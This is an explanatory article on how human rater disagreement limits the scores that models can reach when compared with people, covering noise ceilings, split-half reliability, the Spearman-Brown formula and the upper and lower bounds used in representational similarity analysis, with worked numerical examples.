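# Human disagreement and noise ceilings in scoring how humanlike a model's behaviour is

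## What a model is compared with when it is scored against people

Researchers score a model against people by putting the same questions to both and measuring how closely the model's answers match the human ones. Psychologists use these scores to test theories of perception and judgement, and AI researchers use them to decide whether a language model can stand in for survey respondents or for the annotators who label data. People don't all give the same answer, so a model that gives one fixed answer to each question can't match every response. If 70% of people answer "yes" to a yes/no item, the model matches 70% of the responses by answering "yes" and 30% by answering "no". Over a hundred items with the same 70/30 split, a model that picks the more popular answer on 95 of them scores 68%, two points below the highest score any fixed set of answers can get.

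Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the general rule for items with any number of labels. The lowest possible error on an item is one minus the share of people who choose its most common label, and averaging those errors over all items gives the limit for the dataset. If readers of a sentence split evenly between four emotions, the best possible model is wrong about three in four of them.

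This kind of limit is called the noise ceiling. It is the best score any model could be expected to reach on a set of human data, given how variable those data are. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) study the equivalent limit for recordings of brain activity. They write that knowing it shows whether a model has room to improve and makes scores comparable across datasets that differ in how noisy they are.

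Noise in human ratings doesn't always fully explain a model's low score. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how safe a place looks with people's ratings of images, and found a correlation of 0.262, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step. The raters disagreed a good deal, so even a perfect predictor would have reached only 0.737, the estimated noise ceiling. The model reached about 35% of that ceiling. Noisy ratings explain the gap between 1 and 0.737, but the larger gap between 0.737 and 0.262 comes from the model's errors.

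### The parts of a comparison

Comparing a model with people needs items, people who answer them on one or more occasions, and a framing, meaning the wording, order, response format and setting of the questions. It also needs the model's answers and a score that compares them with the human answers.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, made such a comparison for six neural networks that might explain how people see faces. The items were pairs of faces, in sets of 72. A separate group of 12 online participants judged each set, for a total of 864 participants. On each screen, a participant dragged six pairs along a scale from "same person" at the bottom to the most dissimilar pair at the top. A network's answer for each pair was the dissimilarity between its internal representations of the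 two faces. The score was the rank correlation between the participant's and the network's answers, which depends only on how each ordered the six pairs. The researchers computed it for each participant on each screen and then averaged.

The highest attainable score depends on which human answers a model is compared with. If Guo and colleagues had compared each network with the average ranking of the 12 participants, some individual differences would have cancelled out and this ceiling would have been higher, even with the same networks and faces. Inoshita makes this dependence explicit by defining the human answers to an item relative to a population, a set of guidelines, a context and a list of permitted labels. A ceiling that holds for adults choosing among seven emotions may not hold for teenagers, or for adults choosing among 27.

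A model's score also depends on whether the model is compared with the average of several people's ratings or with one person's. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rate the quality of scientific figures, reports that its agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that the two percentages measure different things. Averaging removes most of the raters' individual quirks, so the average is easier to match than a second person's rating. Scoring each rater against the average of the others would give a fairer human figure.

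### Why human answers vary

Some of the variation in a set of human answers comes from the items. Nearly everybody finds a lemon more sour than a banana, and a model of taste should reproduce that. Differences between items are usually the signal the researcher set out to explain.

People also differ from one another in lasting ways. One guest loves coriander, another thinks it tastes of soap, and both will say the same next month. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed the answers of 2,057 people to 49 items on two occasions. After removing each item's average, it attributed about 55% of the remaining variance on a single occasion to stable reactions of particular people to particular items, separate from a person's general tendency to answer high or low. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed and others consistently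 diverged, a pattern that random scatter around one right answer would not produce.

The same person may also rate a film differently from one day to the next, giving it four stars on Friday night and three on Monday morning. Many datasets can't show how often this happens, because each person answered each question only once. With such data, researchers can't tell whether two people's ratings differ because of a passing mood or a lasting difference in taste.

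Framing is another source of variation. A shopper may think better of mince labelled "75% lean" than of the same mince labelled "25% fat". Presentation can also change how much people disagree. *SCRIBE* (2026) compared the reliability of human judgments under different presentations, where reliability is the share of variance in a set of measurements that would recur if someone repeated them. Judgments of items out of context were more reliable than judgments in either of two contextual conditions, by 0.10 and 0.13 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

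*SciFigQual-Bench* also seems to support this. When raters judged how well a figure agreed with its caption, two raters' scores were within a point of each other for 50.0% of items that came with text citing the figure and 59.5% of items that did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups, of 807 and 393 items, make up the full evaluation set of 1,200. The raters were therefore judging different figures in each group, and the figures with citing text may have been harder to judge.

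Finally, people make mistakes, such as ticking the box next to "agree" when they meant to tick "agree" itself. Mistakes are hard to tell from honest disagreement afterwards, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate the two in natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another. Annotators explained their labels, then checked their own labels and explanations and those of their peers. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.35 before the checks, 0.50 after annotators withdrew labels they no longer stood by, and 0.69 after the peer check. A good part of the apparent disagreement was therefore error, though perhaps less than the last figure suggests, since peers may also reject a reading that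 is merely unusual. *VariErr NLI* argues that annotators would not agree perfectly even in data without errors.

The pattern of disagreement can help to distinguish real ambiguity from carelessness, because ambiguity causes confusion between particular labels, while carelessness tends to spread it across all of them. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked at people labelling political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, the most common confusion was between "negative" and "neutral". The paper attributes this to the indirect way Setswana speakers express criticism and does not count it as error. In later batches, confusion grew between all pairs of labels, and a chance-corrected measure of agreement fell from 92 to 60 out of 100 over the course of the project. The paper attributes this to a worsening annotation process,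 including people who labelled without paying attention.

### What the model has to predict

Whether any of these sources counts as noise depends on what the model is meant to predict. The target may be the group's answer, either the average or the modal (most common) answer. It may also be the label distribution, which is the share of people who choose each possible answer, or the answer of one particular person.

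On the 70/30 item, "yes" is a perfect prediction of the modal answer. It is a poor prediction of the label distribution because it omits the 30% who answer "no". Predicting one person's answer requires finding out which group that person is in.

Inoshita distinguishes three similar tasks, scoring a model against one randomly drawn annotator, against the majority vote, or against the whole distribution, and warns that mixing them up produces inconsistent results. Even the majority vote is somewhat noisy when few people vote. If 70% of a population would answer "yes" to an item and 30% would answer "no", three people drawn at random will produce a "no" majority about 22% of the time, and a model that correctly answers "yes" will then be marked wrong. This matters in practice because GoEmotions, the collection of emotion-labelled texts that Inoshita mainly uses, averages 3.41 annotators per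 text.

A lasting difference between people is noise when predicting the average but signal when predicting one person's answer. If a guest who hates coriander happens to be in the sample, she lowers the mean rating a little, and a different sample would give a different mean. But her dislike helps predict her own rating. Maier and colleagues' definition of noise reflects this. They define the reproducible part of a response as what one would expect given the attributes that stay fixed during a recording, such as who the subject is and how the experiment is set up, and noise as whatever is left over.

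The 70% limit applies to a model that doesn't know who is answering. Suppose that in one town, seven people in ten always answer "yes" and the other three always answer "no", while in a second town, everyone answers "yes" on seven days out of ten. A single large survey would return the same counts in both. A model that knew each resident could match every answer in the first town, but no more than 70% in the second, even if it knew everyone's habits perfectly. Only asking the same people again would distinguish the two towns. The 55% in *Item-Mean Surrogates* suggests that real survey respondents fall somewhere between these two cases.

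Framing effects can also be either noise or signal, depending on the research question. A pollster who wants to know what people think of a tax will treat the effect of wording as noise and try to average it out over several versions of the question. A psychologist studying whether a language model is swayed by the same wordings as people needs to measure that effect.

### The noise ceiling and the human baseline

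Papers often compare a model's score with "human performance". This is usually a human baseline, the score one person gets when scored against other people in the same way as the model. That person has quirks and lapses that a perfect model of the group would not have, so the human baseline can be well below the noise ceiling, although readers may mistake it for the limit.

How far a single rater falls below the best score a model could reach depends on the data. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored each of 140 short speeches, nearly all by learners of English. One rater's fluency scores correlated at about 0.62 with the consensus. A perfect model could have reached about 0.99, because replacing some of the 80 raters would barely change their average.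 The reliability of that average is 0.979, compared with 0.371 for a single rater's scores, so reliability is a property of a particular set of measurements, not of the raters themselves.

Uehara's automated scorer, which combines speech timing with a language model's judgement, reached 0.818. That is above the typical rater's 0.62 and about 83% of the maximum. "Single-human ceiling" is a poor name for the 0.62 figure, because it is a human baseline and scores can go well above it. The baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because Uehara gives 0.73 for the median rater, though the scorer beats both figures.

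*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also calls both quantities ceilings but distinguishes between them. In the study, 320 people in the United States rated how strongly they associated attributes such as broad shoulders with women, men and non-binary people. The study correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's to find the level of a typical rater. It then estimated how well the true population average would correlate with the sample average to find the limit for an ideal model. Several models matched or passed the typical rater, but that doesn't show how far they were from the ideal. A model can score slightly above the estimated limit by chance because the sample is finite.

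Inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different people give the same answer to the same item, is not a ceiling either. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this with simulated annotators. Each item had a single number, and annotators were more likely to label an item positive if its number was higher. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 labels, half from each of two annotators, and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 (a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other.

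The 70/30 item shows why. Two people picked at random agree on it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58% of the time, while a steady "yes" matches 70% of people. (Both examples give 58 by coincidence.) The model does better because it always gives the more likely label, and each annotator sometimes doesn't. The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person answering twice. This means that test-retest agreement, how consistently the same person answers on two occasions, doesn't cap a model's score either. However, the model does need the right information. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues let the annotators use a second number that the model never saw. When that number carried enough weight, the model could score below the annotators' agreement with each other.

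## Computing the highest possible correlation from repeated human ratings

When people rate items on a scale, such as how fluent a speech sounds from 0 to 10, researchers usually score a model by the correlation between its ratings and the average human rating. The noise ceiling for this score is the square root of the reliability of the average human rating. If that reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8.

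### Why the ceiling is a square root

Suppose ten people rate the sweetness of thirty desserts. The signal is the part of each dessert's average rating that would recur if ten other people from the same population rated it. The rest is noise, which can arise, for example, because one rater has just brushed his teeth. Reliability is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the observed averages. If the signal has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, the averages have a variance of 4 and a reliability of 0.75.

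A model that knows only the desserts can predict the signal, but it can't predict who has just brushed his teeth. The noise therefore adds nothing to the covariance between the model's predictions and the ratings, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. It does spread the ratings out, though, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of each set of numbers. In the example, noise raises the standard deviation of the ratings from √3 to √4, which multiplies the correlation by √(3/4). In general:

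correlation with the ratings = correlation with the signal × √reliability

A perfect model has a correlation of 1 with the signal, so its score is the square root of the reliability. The tutorial *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* reaches the same result by defining the ceiling as the highest correlation that any function of the items could achieve, then proving that a model giving the expected rating of each item achieves it. Stretching or shifting those ratings doesn't change the correlation, so a model that rates every dessert three points too low can still reach the ceiling.

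The formula is a special case of the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Dividing the observed correlation between the model's answers and the human ratings by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. A model that always gives the same answer to the same item has a reliability of 1, so the divisor is the square root of the human ratings' reliability.

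*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied the full formula to pairs of AI models. For each question in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, it estimated how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed a model's accuracy, using 20 attempts with the text and 20 without. The estimates were noisy for every model, but the square root in the formula was at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as 0.22 or more. The observed correlations were close to zero, which noise alone could not explain.

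The ceiling can also account for noise in the model. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compared neural networks with people's judgments of how authentic images look, measured the agreement among ten variants of a network, multiplied it by the human reliability, and took the square root. With a human reliability of 0.64 and a model reliability of 0.81, the ceiling drops from 0.80 to 0.72. The lower ceiling is useful for testing whether noise in the human ratings and the model could explain a gap, but it is too lenient for judging a single network, because the network's instability is a fault of the model, not the human data.

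### How the ceiling rises with more raters

Averaging leaves the signal alone and shrinks the noise. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the signal makes up a share r of their variance and noise makes up the remaining 1 − r. In the average of n raters with independent noise, the noise falls to (1 − r)/n. The reliability of the average is then r divided by r + (1 − r)/n, which rearranges to:

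R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910, and psychologists used it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. Here, raters take the place of test questions. With a single-rater reliability of 0.37, it gives these ceilings:

| Raters in the average | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling |
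|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Most of the increase in the ceiling comes from the first few raters. Going from one rater to five raises it by about 0.25, and adding another 75 raises it by about 0.13.

Raw scores rise with the number of raters too. A model whose correlation with the signal is 0.8 would score about 0.49 against one rater, 0.69 against the average of five and 0.79 against the average of eighty. Raw correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore hard to compare.

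### A check with eighty raters

Uehara tested the speech scorer on an existing collection, the ICNALE Global Rating Archive. The archive can also be used to check these formulas, because its 80 or so raters all scored the same speeches on ten criteria. If two raters share one signal and are equally noisy, the correlation between them should equal the reliability of one rater. For fluency, the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.393, close to the 0.371 that Uehara estimated for one rater's reliability from the reliability of the 80-person average.

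The correction for attenuation also gives the expected correlation between one rater and the consensus. Because both are noisy, this is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60. The measured value of 0.62 is close to this, and the other nine criteria gave values between 0.57 and 0.62. The ceiling of 0.99 is √0.979, the square root of the consensus's reliability alone.

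An automated scorer that always gives the same speech the same score has none of a single rater's noise, so it outperforms the typical rater once its correlation with the signal passes about 0.61. It may still make systematic mistakes, such as marking down everyone who pauses for effect, which keep it below the ceiling however many people rate the speeches.

Uehara's scorer agreed with the consensus at 0.818, better than 81% of the raters did. That puts it between the average of three typical raters, which would score about 0.79 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the average of four, which would score about 0.83. The average of ten would score about 0.91.

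The raters' scores varied widely, however. A quarter of them scored about 0.80 or higher and the best scored 0.88, so the mean of 0.62 must include some very low scores. With 130 speeches compared, chance is very unlikely to have raised a rater from 0.61 to 0.88. The Spearman-Brown formula treats all raters as equally noisy, so "three to four people" means people drawn at random from this panel, although the best rater alone beat the scorer.

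### Estimating reliability from two halves

Few projects can afford 80 raters. A common alternative is to divide the raters at random into two halves, average the ratings within each half and correlate the two sets of averages across items, which gives the split-half reliability. This describes an average of only half the raters, so the researcher then applies the Spearman-Brown formula with n = 2, which gives 2h/(1 + h), where h is the correlation between the halves. If h is 0.47, the whole group's average has a reliability of 0.64, and the ceiling is 0.8.

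The correlation between the halves is not a ceiling, because a model can correlate with one half more strongly than the other half does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared language models' predictions with real respondents' answers, splitting the respondents in half 1,000 times. On one ranking of the survey questions, which concerned ideology, the two halves correlated at only 0.35, while a model with extra training on data from 2024 correlated with a half at 0.47. This was possible because the model's predictions carried no sampling noise. A noise-free prediction could have reached about √0.35, or 0.59, so the model was still below the ceiling. The study notes that these formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, which Uehara also used.

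Different random splits give different estimates, so researchers average over many of them. *Reaction time task reliability is more accurately computed* (2024) found that one kind of reaction-time score, from 30 participants and 256 trials, needed around 5,400 splits for a stable estimate. Averaging reduces the variation caused by random splitting, but not the error from having few items or few raters.

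When the signal is weak, the halves may correlate negatively by chance, and a negative number has no real square root. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, which deals with brain scans, sets the ceiling to zero in such cases. Maier and colleagues show that this kind of cut-off biases the ceiling upwards for weak signals, because it raises negative estimates to zero but doesn't lower estimates that are too high by chance. They advise averaging the corrected correlations over all splits before applying the cut-off and taking the square root. The tutorial takes the square root for each split and then averages, which makes little difference when the halves agree well.

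### Maximum correlation and maximum explained variance

The last step, taking the square root, is easy to forget because the two halves already produce a correlation. Van Bree and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* that split-half reliability, R, is the largest share of variance a model can explain, not the largest correlation it can reach. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the highest possible correlation is √R. Using R instead sets the ceiling too low and makes models look better than they are. Van Bree and colleagues' literature review suggests that this is the most common way of interpreting R.

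Suppose the human average has a reliability of 0.64 and a model correlates with it at 0.6. The model explains 0.36 of the total variance, which is 56% of the 0.64 it could explain. A researcher who takes 0.64 as the maximum correlation, instead of its square root, 0.8, will divide 0.6 by 0.64 and report that the model reaches 94% of the ceiling. Squaring that ratio puts the share of explainable variance at 88% instead of 56%.

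*Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* divides the model's correlation, r, by the corrected split-half correlation, R, then squares the result and mistakenly labels it the percentage of variance explained. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which predicts the problems on which an AI model will improve with further training, uses the correct share, r²/R. The mistaken version is too large by a factor of 1/R. This hardly matters when reliability is 0.95, but at a reliability of 0.5 it doubles the figure, and a model with a correlation of 0.6 would seem to explain 144% of the explainable variance.

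The same result can also be reported as two quite different percentages. Uehara's scorer reaches about 83% of the highest possible correlation, which means it explains about 68% of the explainable variance. A paper that reports only a "percentage of the noise ceiling" should specify whether the percentage is of correlation or variance.

### Intraclass correlation

Researchers can also estimate reliability without splitting the raters by separating the variance between items from the variance within them. *Assessing reliability in neuroimaging research through intra-class effect decomposition (ICED)* defines the intraclass correlation as the variance between units divided by the total variance. For human ratings, the units are the items.

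Suppose eight people rate each item, ratings of the same item have a variance of 3, and the item averages have a variance of 1.5. Noise adds 3/8 = 0.375 to the variance of the averages, leaving 1.125 for the signal. The averages have a reliability of 1.125/1.5 = 0.75, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.87. For a single rater, the reliability is 1.125/(1.125 + 3) = 0.27.

*SCRIBE* used this method for nearly 12,000 ratings of how strongly a word suggests a property, such as how much "bus" suggests motion. People saw each word alone, in a sentence that played the property down ("The bus was parked at the station") or in one that played it up ("The bus sped down the highway"). Items had between 8 and 20 ratings, so the researchers drew eight per item, repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. They then compared the human averages with the combined ratings of four language models:

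| How people saw the word | Reliability, one rater | Reliability, average of eight | Noise ceiling | Models' correlation | Share of ceiling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| Property played down | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.81 (0.74–0.86) |
| Property played up | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.75 (0.67–0.82) |

The raw correlations suggest that the models handled words in sentences less well than words alone. Dividing the correlations by the ceiling removes the difference for sentences that played the property down, so noisier human ratings can account for it. Some of the difference remains for sentences that played the property up, but the intervals overlap, so what remains may be due to chance.

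The researchers also scored an older set of human ratings against their own ratings of words alone, and the older set reached 84% of the ceiling. The models' 80% is therefore close to what another group of people achieved, though the older ratings also contain noise. The models tended to rate lower than people, which the correlation does not show. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average rating for words alone was 2.18, compared with 3.23 for people. Anyone who needs the ratings themselves, and not only their pattern, would have to correct for this difference.

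Different people rated different items in *SCRIBE*, so a harsh rater lowered only some of the averages, and harshness should count as noise. When everyone rates every item, a harsh rater lowers all the averages equally, which doesn't affect the correlation. In that case, researchers should subtract each rater's mean before estimating the noise, or the ceiling will be too low. Maier and colleagues give the same advice for repeated brain recordings.

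### Dividing by a low ceiling

A ceiling can be low even when the raters were careful, because it also depends on how much the items differ. ERP Info's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* describes a hypothetical Dr. Sloppy, who tests participants at different times of day and with different assistants. This makes her participants' scores differ more from one another, so her measure is more reliable than that of her colleague Dr. Careful. A wider spread of items raises the ceiling in the same way. If the thirty desserts range from lemon sorbet to treacle tart, the signal might have a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, which gives a ceiling of 0.87. Thirty treacle tarts might have a signal variance of only 0.5, and the same raters, with the same noise, would then give a ceiling of 0.58.

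Dividing a score by the ceiling adjusts for differences in ceiling between datasets, but it enlarges the error along with the score. Suppose a model correlates at 0.30 with the human averages in two datasets of 100 items each, with ceilings of 0.9 and 0.4. The ceiling-normalised scores are 0.33 and 0.75. With 100 items, a 95% interval for the raw correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. After division, the interval is about 0.13 to 0.53 in the first dataset and 0.3 to 1.2 in the second. In the second dataset, the model may therefore have reached the ceiling, or it may be at less than a third of it.

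The ceiling is uncertain too. A ceiling of 0.4 means the two halves of the raters correlate at only about 0.09. In a single split over 100 items, that correlation could easily fall anywhere between −0.11 and 0.28. The top of this range gives a ceiling of 0.66 and a normalised score of 0.45. If the correlation is negative, neither the ceiling nor the normalised score can be computed. In the first dataset, where the halves correlate at 0.68, the same calculation gives a ceiling between 0.85 and 0.94, so the normalised score barely changes.

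One precaution is to drop the cases with the lowest ceilings. *SCRIBE* did this in its analysis of brain scans, keeping only the locations with a ceiling above 0.4. Another is to resample the items at random many times and recompute the score and the ceiling each time, which gives an interval that accounts for error in both. Reporting the raw correlation and the ceiling beside the normalised score also helps, because readers can then see whether a score of about 0.75 came from 0.68 divided by 0.9 or from 0.30 divided by 0.4.

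### Shared noise and raters in camps

All these calculations assume that the raters share one signal and that their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent if something affects every rater at once. Suppose people rate how safe different forms of transport feel the day after a plane crash. The crash lowers everybody's rating of flying, so both halves of the raters show the drop and the split-half method counts it as signal, although people asked a month later might not show it. Maier and colleagues point out that such shared noise inflates every ceiling estimate they examine.

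Adding raters doesn't remove the noise they share. If one rater's variance is 30% signal, 10% shared noise and 60% independent noise, averaging over a very large panel removes only the independent noise. The estimated ceiling then approaches 1, but a model with no information about the source of the shared noise can't achieve a correlation with the panel's average above √(0.3/0.4), or about 0.87.

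When raters split into groups with different tastes, the estimate is too low. Suppose ten people rate dishes, and five of them love chilli while the other five hate it. Tastes common to everyone account for 30% of the variance in each person's ratings, feelings about chilli for another 30%, and independent noise for 40%. The ratings of two people in the same group correlate at 0.6, but those of two people in opposite groups correlate at zero because their disagreement about chilli cancels out the tastes they share.

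In the average of all ten, the two camps' preferences cancel out, leaving only common taste and a little noise, so the ceiling is √(0.30/0.34), or 0.94. But a random split often puts more chilli lovers in one half than the other. This makes the halves disagree for a reason that doesn't affect the full average, which lowers the estimated ceiling to 0.89. Maier and colleagues derive the same shortfall for brain recordings that differ between subjects or sessions, and show that it shrinks as the number of recordings grows.

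The shortfall is larger when the target is one person's ratings. In a large panel with the same two camps, the average correlation between raters would be about 0.30, so the estimated ceiling for predicting one rater would be √0.30, or 0.55. A model that knew which camp the person belonged to could reach √0.60, or 0.77, and more if it also knew that person's individual tastes.

Comparing different ways of splitting the raters in half can reveal groups that disagree with each other. Condon's review of reliability methods for tests covers estimates based on the worst, average and best ways of splitting a test in half. Researchers could compute the same estimates for splits of raters. In the chilli example, random halves correlate at about 0.66 on average, but separating the chilli lovers from the chilli haters gives a correlation of zero. A gap that wide suggests that the raters don't share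 a single signal. With many raters and few items, though, some splits will have low correlations by chance.

Where camps are likely, the estimated ceiling is best treated as a lower bound. Studies that compare models with brains often estimate both a lower and an upper bound, partly by comparing each person with the average of the others. If only a lower bound is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the ceiling-normalised score, capped at 1. A model that correlated at 0.70 with the ten diners' average would get a range of 0.70 to 0.79, which includes the correct value of about 0.75.

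## Upper and lower bounds from the comparison of models with brains

Neuroscientists who compare models with brains often report a lower and an upper bound for the noise ceiling. One widely used way to compute these bounds comes from representational similarity analysis, which compares a model with a brain by looking at which stimuli produce similar responses in each.

In a typical experiment, a participant lies in a scanner and looks at, say, 92 pictures. Each picture produces a pattern of activity across a brain region's voxels, the small cubes of tissue that the scanner measures separately. For every pair of pictures, the researcher calculates how different the two patterns are, for example as one minus their correlation. The dissimilarities for all 4,186 pairs make up that participant's table. The researcher then makes a table from the model's internal responses to the same pictures.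 The comparison uses only the tables, so nobody has to work out which voxel corresponds to which part of the model.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing only the order of the dissimilarities, since brain scans may distort their size. The model's score is the average of its rank correlations with the participants' individual tables. Averaging the correlations doesn't reduce the noise in each table, so the ceiling is similar to the one for a single rater and lower than the one for an average of raters.

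### How the two bounds work

The noise ceiling is the expected score of the true model, whose table matches the dissimilarities that noise-free recordings would show. Nobody has that model, so Nili and colleagues estimate its score from the participants' tables. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's table with the average of all the tables, including that participant's own. For the lower bound, they correlate it with the average of the other participants' tables. Each bound is the mean of these correlations over participants.

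Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each look at pictures of a cat, a dog, a cup and a bus. Their brain scans rank the six pairs from most similar (1) to most different (6):

| Pair | Noise-free order | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| cup and bus | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.67 |
| cat and cup | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| dog and cup | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
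| cat and bus | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.33 |
| dog and bus | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.67 |

The true model predicts the noise-free order. It correlates at 0.89 with Ann's ranks, 0.89 with Ben's and 0.71 with Cleo's, for an average score of 0.83. Each participant's ranks correlate at 0.88 with the average of all three, so the upper bound is 0.88. Each participant's ranks correlate at 0.72 with the average of the other two, so the lower bound is 0.72.

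The upper bound is too high because the average contains some of each participant's noise. Ben's and Cleo's scans both happened to show a bigger difference between the cup and the bus than between the cat and the cup, so the average has those two pairs the wrong way round. This error brings the average closer to their tables, but a model could only make the same error by luck. Leaving Cleo out removes her noise from the average she is compared with. However, that average then comes from only two people, and their noise makes it a poor substitute for the noise-free order, so the lower bound is too low.

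No model can exceed the upper bound on the data at hand. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Advanced topics in RSA*, explains this by treating each participant's table as a point in space. When the tables have the same mean and spread, the squared distance between two points is proportional to one minus their correlation. The average table is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the participants, so it has the highest average correlation with them.

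The true model can score below the lower bound, which is below its score only on average. For example, if the recordings were the same but the noise-free order had the dog and cup third and the cat and cup fourth, the true model would score 0.70, just under the lower bound.

Adding participants narrows the range. If the tables of any two participants correlate at *r*, then with *n* participants:

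lower bound = r √((n − 1) / (1 + (n − 2) r))

upper bound = √((1 + (n − 1) r) / n)

With *r* at 0.4, the bounds are:

| Participants | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Both approach √0.4, or 0.63, which is also the ceiling for predicting a single rater whose reliability is 0.4.

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, interpret the two bounds as scores of a single, extremely flexible model. It has a separate adjustable number for every pair of stimuli, so it can produce any table, including the true one. The upper bound is this model's score when researchers fit it to all the participants and test it on the same people. The model is then overfitted, meaning it has learned the noise along with the signal. The lower bound is its cross-validated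 score, from fitting it to all but one participant and testing it on the one left out. The noise it has learned doesn't recur in the new person, so it tends to do worse than the true model, which needs no fitting.

### What it means to reach the ceiling

The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *has anyone seen the toolbox* (2014), which announces the software that Nili and colleagues describe, says that a model that reaches the ceiling fully explains the data, that any remaining mismatch is due to noise, and that it is time to stop working on the model. Nili and colleagues' paper adds that if the ceiling is far below 1, researchers should improve the experiment, because better data might expose faults that the noise was hiding. Schütt and colleagues are also more cautious, saying only that the data can't rule out a model that reaches the ceiling.

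A simulation by Nili and colleagues shows that a wrong model can reach the ceiling if the score barely penalises the kind of errors it makes. They simulated recordings for 12 participants from a known dissimilarity table, so they knew which model was true. When they scored the models with a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-a, only the true model reached the ceiling range. When they used Spearman's rank correlation, two simpler models also reached it, and both significantly outscored the true one. The simpler models sorted the pictures into categories and predicted the same dissimilarity for many pairs. These ties avoided ranking pairs with similar dissimilarities, whose order noise often reverses, and Spearman's correlation rewards this too generously.

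The choice of pictures also affects which model appears better. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 pictures, then simulated experiments that each used a small sample of them. Statistical tests that allowed for differences between participants but not between pictures should have wrongly declared a winner 5% of the time. With 40 participants they did so 60% of the time, and the error rate rose with the number of participants. An experiment with many participants can therefore measure precisely which model is better on 50 particular pictures but still be misleading about pictures in general.

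### A ceiling for the wrong data

A well-known claim that a model had reached the ceiling rested on a mismatch between the score and the ceiling. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The best match was a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled images. None of its layers reached the ceiling range, although the last two came close.

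The researchers then added three classifiers that separated living from non-living things, faces from other objects, and bodies from other objects. They weighted the classifiers and the network's layers to fit the brain data, then tested the combination on images they had not used for fitting. It reached the ceiling range, and they concluded that it fully explained the human data.

*Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity* (Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2020) corrected a mistake in the original study's noise ceiling. That study had averaged the human data across participants before the analysis, to make them comparable with recordings from macaques, but the ceiling on its charts described how much individual participants varied.

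Suppose four participants' tables correlate with one another at 0.4. The bounds for predicting individuals are then 0.52 and 0.74. But the average of the four tables has a reliability of 0.73, so a perfect model could correlate with it at 0.85. A model that correlates with the average at 0.65 would fall between the bounds for individuals, but it would reach only about three quarters of the correct ceiling.

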